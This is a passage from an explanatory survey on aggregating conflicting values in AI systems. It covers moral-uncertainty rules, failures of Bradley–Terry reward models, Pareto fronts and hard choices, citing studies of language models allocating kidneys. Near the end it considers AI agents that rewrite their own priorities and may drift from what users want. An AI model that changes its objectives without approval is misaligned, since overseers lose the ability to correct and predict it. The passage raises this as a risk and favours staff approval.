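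*MET* (2026) lets a language model choose the rule. Its prompt lists five approaches to moral uncertainty, including committing to one framework, choosing the most probable answer, maximising expected value and choosing the least harmful outcome. In the clinic example, committing to one framework would select C, expected value would select E and maximin would select B, all from the same scores and credences, so a model that can choose the rule for each case can also choose the result. There is little evidence on which rule to give the model. Yuan and colleagues, who pooled moral judgements from several models, compared their method only with averaging.

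### Filtering policies and then minimising regret

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses between policies, which specify what to do in each situation that may arise. The system first finds the Pareto front by discarding every policy that another dominates, judging by the expected results under each theory. It then chooses from the front without adding up the theories' scores.

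It then assesses the decision in hindsight from each possible outcome. Under a given theory, an outcome counts against a policy if another policy could have led to a better outcome and also had better prospects when the decision was made. A policy's non-acceptability is the probability of such outcomes, summed over the theories. The system chooses the policy with the lowest total.

Kolker and colleagues give the example of a company that can either sell a beauty product or research a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. If it sells the beauty product, it will regret missing the chance to save lives, so that choice has a non-acceptability of 1. Researching the drug has a non-acceptability of 0 because it had the better prospects, so the company has nothing to regret even if the research fails.

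The main test is about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each ten-minute step without insulin, and Carla has a 10% chance in each step if he takes hers. Stakeholders can rank the theories by priority or leave them equal, so the method doesn't use credences.

| Theories considered | Choice | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
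| Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare, equal priority | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | 0 |
| Both equal, plus an absolute rule against stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare first, plus a rule that allows stealing with compensation | Steal and pay | 0.147 |

With equal priority, stealing has a non-acceptability above 0, which Kolker and colleagues attribute to the chance that Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. The absolute rule against stealing raises the figure by 0.128 but doesn't change the choice. This increase equals 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8, which is probably the chance that Hal survives two steps and avoids arrest, and so gets to steal. So the rule adds little to the total, mainly because Hal will probably die before he can break it. Someone who believes stealing is absolutely prohibited would be unlikely to accept that as a reason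 to plan a theft.

The method also shares a weakness with following the most credible theory. Because non-acceptability is summed over the theories, entering the same theory twice doubles its effect. The method's advantage is that it needs no common unit, since it uses only which outcomes and prospects are better according to each theory.

The computation takes less than a tenth of a second for Hal's problem, which has only 286 combinations of situation and time. Kolker and colleagues expect computing time to grow exponentially and recommend the method for small problems. They considered keeping only the policies that some weighted sum would choose. This list is usually shorter than the front, but it may omit the policy with the lowest non-acceptability, just as it would omit B in the clinic.

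## Reward models that learn one score from many evaluators

The clinic's staff can spend an afternoon comparing five proposals, but the developer of a language model that answers millions of questions can't do that for every answer. Here the proposals are the model's responses, and the developer usually trains a reward model to give each one a single score. As in the feedback training that Conitzer and colleagues discuss, evaluators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. The developer then fits a reward function r to the pooled choices and trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards.

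The fitting usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that an evaluator picks response a over response b with probability

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The best-fitting rewards make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the loss

L(r) = the sum of ln(1 + e^(r(loser) − r(winner))) over all recorded choices.

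This formula has no variable for who made each choice. If two evaluators prefer E to B and one prefers B, the data look the same as if one indecisive evaluator had picked E two times out of three. Fitting the model therefore aggregates the evaluators' preferences by treating a conflict of values as random error around a shared ranking.

Suppose the clinic's three evaluators compare every pair on the front. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.53 for E, 0.17 for B, −0.17 for A and −0.53 for C, the same order as the Borda count. The orders match because, at the lowest loss, the model predicts exactly as many wins for each proposal as it actually had. A proposal's predicted wins rise with its reward, so if the evaluators compare every pair equally often, proposals with more wins get higher rewards. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) credits this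 result to Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues.

A reward fitted this way satisfies the Pareto condition, because a proposal that every evaluator prefers to another always has more wins. It also shares the Borda count's weakness, so leaving D in the comparisons would again make B tie with E.

### Rewards built from features

So far each proposal has had a reward of its own, which is no help with a response that nobody has compared. A reward model must therefore calculate the reward from features of the response. In the simplest version, which Ge and colleagues call linear social choice, a response has d numerical features x₁ to x_d, and its reward is

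r(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_dx_d.

The weights θ define a direction in the space of features, and a response gets a higher score the further it lies in that direction. Each evaluator ranks the responses by their own direction, which the developer doesn't know. The set-up resembles a real reward model whose last layer is linear and whose earlier layers stay fixed.

With fewer features than responses, many rankings become impossible. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three responses with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them in increasing or decreasing order of that feature, but it cannot produce the other four possible rankings.

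Ge and colleagues' main negative result, Theorem 3.1, covers every rule that picks the weights by minimising a total loss. For each recorded choice, the rule applies a function ℓ to the loser's reward minus the winner's. The theorem has two conditions:

- ℓ takes a value somewhere that is lower than ℓ(0). Otherwise, giving every response a reward of zero would minimise the loss.
- ℓ is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex.

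The Bradley–Terry loss meets both conditions. Any rule that uses such a loss violates the Pareto condition for some set of responses and evaluators. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, which requires the rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair if some weights produce it. More data wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that every evaluator ranks every response.

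### How the fit reverses a unanimous preference

Suppose the clinic's reward model uses two features of each proposal, its welfare score and its rights score. Two evaluators compare proposals by welfare alone and a third compares them by rights alone. They judge four new proposals.

| Proposal | Welfare | Rights | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 10 | −0.36 |
| K | 2 | 2 | 0.05 |
| K′ | 2.2 | 3 | 0.02 |
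| N | 10 | 1 | 0.64 |

K′ scores better than K on both welfare and rights, so all three evaluators prefer it. On each of the other five pairs, two evaluators prefer the proposal with more welfare and one prefers the other. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss gives weights of about 0.068 on welfare and −0.043 on rights, and the negative weight on rights causes K to earn a higher reward than K′.

The negative weight arises because the choices record which option won, but not by how much. N beats K by two votes to one, and K beats J by the same margin, so the loss is lowest when the two gaps in reward are similar. But N has eight more points of welfare than K, while K has only one more than J and eight fewer points of rights. If both weights were positive, K could lead J only slightly, if at all. A negative weight on rights widens that gap by counting J's high rights score against it, and the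 same weight also lowers the reward of K′.

The unanimous preference for K′ pulls the weights the other way, but only weakly, because K and K′ have nearly the same features. Compared with the fitted weights, the best-fitting weights that give K and K′ equal rewards would lower the loss per evaluator by 0.015 on that pair but raise it by 0.025 on the other five. The fitted model therefore still ranks K above K′.

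Majority consistency fails too. The majority ranks the proposals in the order N, K′, K, J, and weights of 1 on welfare and 0 on rights would produce that ranking. If each proposal's reward could take any value, K′ would tie with N for the highest reward.

Ge and colleagues' proof extends this idea to every loss the theorem covers. They start with three responses that two groups of evaluators rank in opposite orders, which largely fixes the direction of the reward. They then add a near-copy of each response. If the copies are close enough to the originals, the direction hardly changes, so one copy can be slightly better by every evaluator's standard and still receive a lower reward than its original. As Nasipuri and colleagues note, the proof gives one group the weights (1, 1), which don't produce that group's ranking. A large enough second weight corrects the error.

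### A rule that respects unanimity

One possible repair is to fit the reward to the majority's verdict on each pair instead of to every individual choice. Ge and colleagues prove that this guarantees majority consistency but not the Pareto condition. Every linear rule that uses only majority verdicts sometimes violates the Pareto condition, because a narrow majority and a unanimous one give it the same input. When no weights can satisfy all the majorities, such a rule may reverse the ranking of a pair on which everyone agrees.

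They propose a different rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. A proposal's Copeland score is the number of rivals it beats by majority. The rule fills the ranking from the top. First place goes to the proposal with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of weights can rank first without reversing any unanimous preference. Second place goes to the highest-scoring proposal that can come second given that choice, and so on. In the example, the Copeland scores are 3 for N, 2 for K′, 1 for K and 0 for J, and the rule ranks them in that order.

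The rule satisfies the Pareto condition and pairwise majority consistency. It also has two further guarantees:

- **Majority consistency:** a proposal that most evaluators rank first comes first.
- **Winner monotonicity:** if the winner moves up in somebody's ranking, it still wins.

These guarantees depend on every evaluator's ranking being linear in the features. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that if no weights respect all the unanimous preferences, the rule can't even choose a first-place response. For m responses, the rule may also need to solve about m² optimisation problems. Many different weights produce the same ranking, and the rule doesn't choose between them, even though they can give rewards of different sizes, which affects how a language model trains.

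### Principles in place of people

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats written principles as the evaluators. Under Anthropic's principle-based methods, for example, people or models compare responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, with some discretion over what each principle requires. In this setting, Theorem 3.1 implies that a response can earn a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the Pareto condition matters more here because one response will often be better under every one of a few principles, whereas hundreds of people will rarely all prefer the same response.

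Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible reward functions, polynomials of any fixed degree, can still violate both the Pareto condition and majority consistency. Their proof uses only two features, x and y, and two principles that each depend on one feature, with one principle counted twice. They position the responses so that the best-fitting polynomial is very close to −x − y. The reward then falls as a response does better on either principle, and a response at (δ, δ), for some small positive δ, gets a lower reward than one at (0, 0).

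This construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses for polynomials of degree d, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A polynomial of high enough degree could give each response in a finite data set its own reward, which would restore the Borda order and the Pareto condition for those responses, though not for new ones. The result therefore doesn't show that a flexible model will fail on a particular data set. Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result, for the Pareto condition only, for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. They conjecture that it extends to transformers, the networks behind current language models.

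More detailed features also have a drawback, according to Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. They split the avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and it shrinks as the features become more detailed. The other comes from preferences that no single score can fit, such as the clinic's majority cycle among A, E and C. Each two-to-one vote in the cycle implies a reward gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, but with a single score the three gaps must add up to zero. If the features couldn't distinguish A from C, the cycle would be hidden.

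In experiments on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues found that the total was often lowest when the features had an intermediate level of detail. But more detailed features allow every reward function that coarser ones allow, so adding detail can't raise the lowest achievable loss on the same comparisons. Where the total rose with added detail, the fitting procedure is the more likely cause.

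### Changing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy also show that the right data can restore the Pareto condition for linear rewards. Each comparison has a direction and a length, given by the difference between the two responses' features. Disagreement between evaluators penalises large gaps in reward, which limits the weights. Within that limit, long differences and common directions have the most influence. In the clinic example, J and N are 12.7 units apart and K and K′ only about 1, so the unanimous pair has little influence.

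Their theorem removes this imbalance with several idealised assumptions:

- The comparisons cover every direction in the feature space equally.
- Every comparison has the same length.
- Every evaluator's preferences are linear, and at least two evaluators have different directions.
- The loss is convex, never decreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero.

The best-fitting linear reward then respects every unanimous preference, including those about responses that nobody has compared. The proof uses the symmetry of uniform data, which makes each evaluator's part of the loss depend only on the length of θ and its angle to that evaluator's direction. If θ reversed a preference that all the evaluators share, we could turn θ towards the direction they all prefer, without changing its length, and reduce its angle to every evaluator's direction. This would lower every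 part of the loss, so θ can't have been the best fit.

Even with equal coverage of directions, the Pareto condition can fail if lengths vary from one direction to another, as Hollender and Kraiczy show with a two-dimensional example. The developer can easily remove this variation by dividing each difference by its length before fitting. In the clinic example, this changes the weights to about 1.12 on welfare and 0.28 on rights, which moves K′ above K. But it also moves J above K′, although two of the three evaluators prefer K′.

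Majority consistency can fail even with perfectly uniform data. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here, since a principle with 51% of the votes would determine the reward completely, leaving one with 49% no influence. Covering all directions is the harder requirement in practice, because an embedding, the list of features a language model computes for a text, often has hundreds of dimensions. The paper doesn't work out how many comparisons would be enough.

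As Harsanyi's theorem suggests, a linear reward respects every unanimous preference across the feature space only if it is a weighted sum of the evaluators' own directions with no negative weights. If the clinic knew those directions, it could require the reward to have this form, but a developer usually has only the comparisons.

### How often it happens

These theorems show that violations can occur, but not that they are common. Nasipuri and colleagues measured violations on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups of people who disagree. In each group, five people ranked four statements. They sampled 500 groups at a time, represented each statement as an embedding with 768 features, and fitted linear reward functions.

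| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Nasipuri and colleagues' method | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The method first adds a separate adjustment to each response's linear reward, so that the adjusted rewards respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible, given that majority preferences can form cycles. It then searches for weights that keep both the adjustments and the linear part's errors small. The table shows the errors of the linear part alone, because only that part can score new responses.

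A reversal rate of 2.24% is low but not negligible, since about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous. The much higher rate for majorities is less surprising, because even an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit follows the Borda count instead of the majority.

The improvement may be smaller in practice than in the table. The figures measure how well the rewards match the comparisons used to fit them, and the main text reports no test on new questions. With 768 weights and only four statements per group, a method can fit the recorded preferences closely without learning much about the next group's preferences. The embeddings also stayed fixed, whereas developers often retrain much of the underlying language model, so the rates for commercial reward models could be higher or lower.

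### Keeping the scores separate

A developer can avoid much of this by fitting a separate score for each principle and combining the scores only when the system is in use. If the models score K′ above K on both welfare and rights, a weighted sum with positive weights also ranks K′ higher. The developer can also check for dominance directly and change the weights without collecting new comparisons.

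Separate models can still make mistakes. Developers often limit the size of a model's weights to stop it from fitting noise, and Hollender and Kraiczy show that such a limit can reverse a preference even with a single evaluator. Under a very strict limit, the weights become proportional to the sum of the differences between winners and losers. For a welfare evaluator comparing J, K, K′ and N, that sum is 27.2 on welfare and −26 on rights, so the welfare model would score K above K′, although K′ has more welfare.

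Dhar, Das and Deb (2026), in *Multi-Objective Orchestration of Small Language Model Ensembles*, combine five small language models for mental-health conversations and keep three objectives separate: accuracy, variety among the models' outputs, and low toxicity, used as a rough measure of fairness. A genetic algorithm tries different priorities among the objectives, and for each set of priorities a second procedure finds how much weight to give each model. The best combinations form a Pareto front. For each question, every model generates five candidate responses, and the system picks the one closest in meaning to a weighted average of the models' answers.

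A crisis service could choose a combination from the front that favours accuracy and low toxicity, and a service for reflective conversations could choose a more varied one. Each of these combinations minimises some weighted sum of the objectives. In the clinic example, searching by weighted sums would miss B, but that matters less here because the system can mix the models in any proportion, much as a lottery can mix E and C.

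Dhar and colleagues report that their best combinations of the five small models, the largest of which has 7 billion parameters, outperformed a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. On 100 test questions, the improvements were 0.86% in words shared with human counsellors' answers, 5.84% in shared pairs of words and 7.01% in similarity of meaning. These figures only measure resemblance to the counsellors' answers, not how much accuracy a service would give up for lower toxicity. The toxicity score comes from an automatic classifier applied to the models' completions of 33 phrases such as "The engineer is a". Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier can miss stereotypes and subtler bias, so a combination could look fair on this Pareto front and still treat some patients worse than others.

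## When the choice among the remaining proposals is arbitrary

Suppose the clinic's staff have narrowed their choice to B, which scores 6 with every evaluator, and E, which scores 8 on welfare, 4 on rights and 8 on fairness. Neither dominates the other. There are three possible explanations, and each calls for a different response:

- **B and E are equally good.** The staff lose nothing by taking either.
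- **One is better, but the staff don't know which.** More evidence or thought might tell them, and if they pick now they may get the worse one.
- **B and E are incommensurable.** Neither is better and they aren't equally good, so no further evidence would settle the choice, although it may matter a great deal.

The Pareto front doesn't show which of these situations we are in, or even whether the choice is easy. For example, a proposal scoring 10, 5.9 and 10 wouldn't dominate B, but most people would prefer it without hesitation.

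### The small-improvement test

Philosophers use a test to rule out that two options are equally good. Suppose the staff think that neither B nor E is better, and then somebody finds a way to keep one more promise under E, raising its rights score from 4 to 4.1. This new version, E+, is clearly better than E. If B and E were equally good, E+ would also be better than B, just as adding a gram to one of two equally heavy bags makes it heavier. If the staff still can't say that E+ is better than B, then B and E weren't equally good.

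The staff have to consider all three standards when they make this judgement. Dominance does not help, because no version of E dominates B until E's rights score reaches 6.

The test doesn't distinguish incommensurability from ignorance. If we don't know which of two sealed jars holds more coins, we still won't know after adding one coin to the first. Similarly, staff who think E could be much better or much worse than B will still be unsure after an improvement of 0.1.

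The staff can separate the two by asking whether any missing fact would settle the matter. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) uses a case from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the fight and how miserable his mother would be if he left, he might find neither option better.

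### Parity, vagueness or ignorance

Philosophers disagree about what makes such choices hard. Ruth Chang thinks the options can be on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In Wang's summary of her view, the values behind the options are roughly comparable but can't be traded off at a precise rate, so the reasons the world gives us don't settle the choice. The main objection is that we may not need a fourth relation, because people would hesitate in the same way if the word "better" were just vague.

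John Broome defends that explanation. If E's rights score rises gradually from 4 to 6, E is clearly better than B at 6, but somewhere below that there may be a range in which "E is better than B" is neither true nor false, just as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Chang objects that we may settle a borderline case of baldness however we like, whereas it is never intrinsically permissible to pick arbitrarily between options on a par. A defender of vagueness can reply that some borderline cases matter more than others. For example, whether a patient counts as "terminally ill" may be vague, but we wouldn't decide it by flipping a coin if her treatment depended on the answer.

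On the epistemic view, either one option is better or the two are exactly equal, but we can't tell which. This seems to require implausibly precise facts. With a weighted sum, for example, the choice between E and B depends on whether the weight on rights is below 0.5. There would have to be a fact about whether the correct weight is 0.499 or 0.501, although nothing in anybody's values seems to determine it. Defenders can answer that Sartre's student might know every consequence of his choice and still not know how much each one matters. Wang reports that most philosophers working on the subject reject the epistemic view, and he sets it aside without arguing against it.

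The staff don't need to resolve this dispute, but it affects when they should stop deliberating. If the epistemic view is right, further thought could in principle identify the better proposal, so they should continue while the likely benefit exceeds the harm from delay. On the other two views, there may be no better proposal to identify.

### Kinds of arbitrariness

Once they stop, they still have to choose, and people use the word "arbitrary" for several quite different ways of doing so.

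One way to choose is at random. This works well when patients have equal claims or when little is at stake. Wang sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, though he thinks Chang would object. A random choice is harder to defend when an hour's work could reveal which option is better, or when the people affected deserve an explanation.

A hidden convention can also determine the choice. If the staff's software returns the first proposal on the front, it will always choose A, because the staff happened to list it first. If the software uses equal weights by default, it will choose E. In both cases the choice looks like the result of an analysis, although nobody decided that the list order or the default should settle it.

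Language models can have conventions of this kind too. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. When asked to choose between a young frequent drinker and an old rare drinker in equal health, with no record of earlier answers, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whoever the prompt called Patient A. In another set of questions, swapping the order of the descriptions changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient in 36% of cases, but never changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

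A hidden convention is usually worse than a coin toss, which gives every patient a chance each time. A fixed convention can make the same kind of patient lose repeatedly, and those patients can't object to a rule they don't know about. An open convention is much less objectionable. For instance, the clinic could announce that it will keep its current policy whenever the evaluators leave the matter undecided.

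The staff can also choose for reasons they can state, even though others could reasonably choose differently. They might choose B because patients need to be able to rely on the clinic's word, while a clinic with poorer districts might choose E. The reasons explain the choice, and patients can hold the clinic to them later. This is probably the best of these methods for serious public decisions. It becomes objectionable when the reasons change to suit somebody, for example if the clinic cares only about promises it made to friends of the staff.

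### Why optimisers miss hard choices

Wang calls a choice between incommensurable options a hard choice, and argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't recognise one. An agent that uses scalarisation gives every option a single number, so it always finds that one of two options is better or that they tie.

An agent that uses Pareto optimisation can't recognise hard choices, even though it keeps several scores. Wang's example is a shopper choosing between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Neither bundle dominates the other, so both are on the front whether the shopper likes them equally or finds them incommensurable. Both options can also be on the front when the choice is very easy. An agent with one objective for preventing atrocities and another for eating cake would put both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake on the front.

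Language models seem to be a counterexample, since they readily describe choices as hard. Wang replies that a model recommending one option is predicting text and isn't weighing its own objectives. He also doesn't think an even split in a model's output probabilities is enough to identify a hard choice, because equally good options or missing information can also produce an even split.

He derives three alignment problems from this:

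- **Blockage.** Experts might agree that efficiency and fairness both matter and that no exact weighting of them is correct. An agent with one fixed weighting can't represent what they agree on.
- **Untrustworthiness.** If Sartre's student had found his choice easy, we would think something was wrong with him. We may feel similarly about an agent that never finds a choice hard.
- **Unreliability.** Someone who chooses Lisbon may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it after long thought. A system that learns only from the choice can't tell which.

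The argument from untrustworthiness is the weakest, because it depends on how people feel about the agent. A developer could win their trust by making the agent express hesitation without improving its decisions. Wang also concedes that people have long relied on ordinary software that can't identify hard choices, but he thinks the limitation matters more for AI agents because they do more general work with less supervision.

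### What forced answers hide

The unreliability problem is easier to test, because researchers can compare people's answers with and without the option of not deciding. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave people 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney, describing each patient's age, drinking and number of young dependents. One group of 62 could answer "flip a coin", and another 60 had to choose a patient.

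| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | |

About 30% of the answers in the first group were coin flips. If those people had thought the two patients equally deserving, we would expect them to split evenly when forced to choose, giving the more popular patient about 77% of the forced answers. The actual figure was 83%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the would-be coin flippers must have chosen the more popular patient, so many people who would rather toss a coin seem to lean one way. Ignoring the coin flips overestimates the more popular patient's share, putting it at 89%.

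McElfresh and colleagues found both differences statistically significant, though tests on pooled answers can overstate significance when each person gives 15. They also point out that people avoid deciding for many reasons: the patients may seem too similar, both may seem deserving, or the participant may not want to "play god". Choosing a coin flip therefore doesn't show that a participant considers two patients incommensurable.

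*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that current alignment methods are "flawed from the start" because they don't let people say that two options are incomparable. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) used a simulation to estimate the harm of forcing an answer. A program learned 40 simulated people's priorities from forced comparisons, then used them to choose between five candidates with five features each. The simulated people could be undecided because their priorities conflicted or because no priority favoured either candidate, and the researchers varied how these people answered when undecided.

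| Answer when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important priority that favours one candidate | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choose the candidate most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses are percentages of the difference in value between the best and worst candidates. Forced answers did little harm on average but could cause a serious mistake in an unusual case. Flanigan and Si also found that letting people report indecision can considerably reduce the number of questions needed.

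The simulation may understate the problem because every simulated person had one true set of weights, even when undecided. If two candidates are really incommensurable for someone, no such weights exist, and it isn't clear what "loss" would mean.

### Do language models hesitate?

Dickerson and colleagues put 14 of these kidney cases to their models 60 times each. Across the cases, 17.31% of human answers went against the majority's choice, compared with 0.24% to 6.19% for the eight models with reported figures. The human figure reflects disagreement between people, whereas each model's figure reflects variation in one system's answers. Even so, the comparison shows that asking one model repeatedly is a poor way to find out how much people disagree.

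When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, the models rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less often than people did. Replacing the coin with answers such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on another ten from each. With the coin option included, the best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 45% to 66% accuracy, about the same as a simple decision tree. The models also began to choose the coin, but often when the person had not. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

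A model that always gives the same answer isn't necessarily worse than a hesitant one, because a clinic should treat similar patients alike. But its users can't tell from its answers which cases people disagree about.

### Discretion where principles conflict

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often written principles leave the choice to whoever applies them. They took pairs of chatbot answers from two datasets used to train models to be safe, Anthropic's HH and Peking University's PKU. GPT-4o then judged each pair by 21 principles, one at a time, and could say that a principle favoured neither answer. The researchers sorted the pairs into three groups:

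- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one answer and some favour the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either.

Consensus among principles is the same as dominance among evaluators. If 21 evaluators scored at random without ties, one answer would dominate the other in about one pair in a million. But only 15–20% of the actual pairs were in conflict, probably because many principles were irrelevant to a given pair and others overlapped.

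When there was a consensus among the principles, the human annotators chose the opposite answer in 28.9% of cases in HH and 14.4% in PKU. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary discretion, but some of it may be legitimate. An annotator could have had a good reason that wasn't among the 21 principles, or GPT-4o could have misread a principle. GPT-4o's rate was below 1% in both datasets, but this is weak evidence of good judgement because GPT-4o had also decided which answers the principles favoured.

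Wang points out in discussing this study that conflict between principles doesn't necessarily make a choice hard. One principle may be trivial in a particular case and another decisive. The 15–20% figure is therefore a rough upper limit on how often the answers were incommensurable by these principles.

Buyl and colleagues also offer a way to find hidden conventions. For any two principles, they count how often the annotator sides with each when the two conflict. The clinic could do the same with its past decisions. If the staff sided with welfare in 19 of the last 20 conflicts with rights, they have a policy of putting welfare first, whether or not anyone adopted it.

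### An ensemble that has to agree

Wang's proposed remedy builds on a suggestion by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. Wang would give an agent several reward models, each with its own permissible set of weights. If all the models rate the same option higher, the agent prefers it. If they all rate the two options equally, the agent is indifferent, and if their rankings differ, the choice is hard.

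Suppose the clinic considers two weightings of welfare, rights and fairness permissible.

| Proposal | Weights 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | Weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| E | 6.4 | 5.6 |

The two models rank E and B in opposite orders, so the choice between them is hard. Replacing E with E+ changes the totals only to 6.44 and 5.66, and the models still rank the pair in opposite orders, as the small-improvement test requires. Both models would rank E above B only if E's rights score rose above about 4.67.

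The ensemble can also rule out a proposal on the Pareto front. Both models rank A below the other three proposals, so the staff can drop A even though nothing dominates it.

Neither model ranks B first, because no weighted sum can make B the sole winner. B stays if the staff keep every proposal that no other beats under both weightings, but not if they keep only proposals that come first under at least one. They can avoid excluding compromises in this way by adding a model that isn't a weighted sum, such as a maximin model.

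The result depends heavily on which weightings are permissible. If only one is, the ensemble is an ordinary weighted sum. If every set of positive weights is permissible, the models all rank one proposal above another only when it dominates the other, so the staff still have the whole Pareto front to choose from.

A small change to the range of allowed weights can also change the result. Suppose the weight on rights can be anything from 0.4 up to some limit, and welfare and fairness share the rest equally. If the limit is 0.49, every model ranks E above B and the agent treats the choice as settled, but if the limit is 0.51, some models rank B higher and the choice is hard. The designers therefore have to defend an exact limit instead of an exact weight. Reporting how far E leads or trails B across the range would be more informative. With the higher limit, E's lead ranges from +0.4 to −0.04.

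Somebody also has to set the range of weightings. The staff could include every weighting that one of them sincerely holds, but then a single colleague with extreme views could make almost every choice hard. Leaving out the most extreme views might exclude a reasonable minority. Publishing the range at least lets patients challenge it.

Reward models may disagree because of training errors rather than because they represent different permissible values. Wang distinguishes his proposal from robust optimisation, which assumes that one set of weights is correct but unknown. The models' outputs could look the same whether the disagreement comes from error or from different permissible values. If the disagreement shrinks as the developer adds training data, it probably came from error.

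### Three ways to settle the matter

Wang considers three ways for an agent to proceed once it has identified a hard choice. The agent can refer the choice to a person, pick at random, or revise its own priorities until it prefers one option.

**Referral** keeps value judgements with people who can answer for them, and Chang recommends it for all hard choices. It suits rare, slow decisions like the clinic's yearly policy, but not those of a self-driving car, which might face many hard choices on one journey and can't wait for its passenger to think about them. Even a chatbot that referred every conflict between principles would, at the rate in Buyl and colleagues' data, have to ask a person about 150 to 200 of every 1,000 comparisons. The person may also find the choice just as hard and pick arbitrarily, and how the system presents the options can influence the result.

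**Randomisation** is quick and easy, and it treats equal claims equally. But it breaks the link between the agent's reasons and its choice, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for the result. The clinic would need to record each draw, so that nobody can repeat it until their favourite wins. It should use a proper random number generator because, as Dickerson and colleagues note, earlier studies found that language models are bad at choosing randomly.

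**Revising priorities** is closest to what people do when they think a hard choice through. In Wang's account, Sartre's student would remake himself by deciding which of his commitments comes first. For the clinic's ensemble, this could mean dropping the weighting with 0.6 on rights. The remaining model ranks E above B, but it also ranks B above C, so unlike a coin toss, the revision commits the clinic in other choices too.

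Wang thinks no current AI agent can revise its objectives the way people do, because even self-modifying systems follow learning procedures that people designed for their own purposes. He doesn't conclude that developers should try to build one that can. An agent that can rewrite its priorities might drift from what its users want, and its decisions would be harder to explain. The main argument for building one is that some choices may be too urgent to refer to someone else and too serious to settle by tossing a coin. If an AI agent could ever be accountable for its choices, it would also need to make them for its own reasons, though Wang calls this a big "if". A safer compromise is to let the system propose a change in priorities, which the staff must approve before it takes effect.

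### Repeated choices

A series of defensible choices can still lead to a bad result, as in the earlier swap from B to E and then to D. The ensemble would block that swap, because both models score E above D, but it wouldn't block every such swap. Suppose the clinic uses E, and the staff switch to B because neither seems better. Later someone offers E−, a version of E that scores 0.1 lower with every evaluator. The models still rank E− and B differently, so the staff may switch again, ending up with a proposal that every evaluator scores below E.

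The staff can prevent this by refusing any proposal that is worse, by every permissible weighting, than one they have already given up. But their choice then depends on their history. A clinic that had never used E could accept E−, while this one couldn't, even though both are choosing from the same proposals.

Random picks can cause a similar loss, as the random vote did in the moral parliament. Suppose the clinic picks a policy at random from the front each month, and over 20 months it uses A nine times and C eleven times. The average scores are 5.7 on welfare, 5.85 on rights and 4.45 on fairness, all lower than B's.

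If the monthly scores can be added up, always choosing B isn't the best plan either. Like the earlier 60–40 lottery, six months of E and four of C would match B on welfare and rights and beat it on fairness. The staff should therefore compare plans for the whole period before settling any single month. They would also need to score the plans afresh, because a changing policy may make it harder for patients to rely on the clinic's promises.

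## Presenting the trade-offs and testing the result

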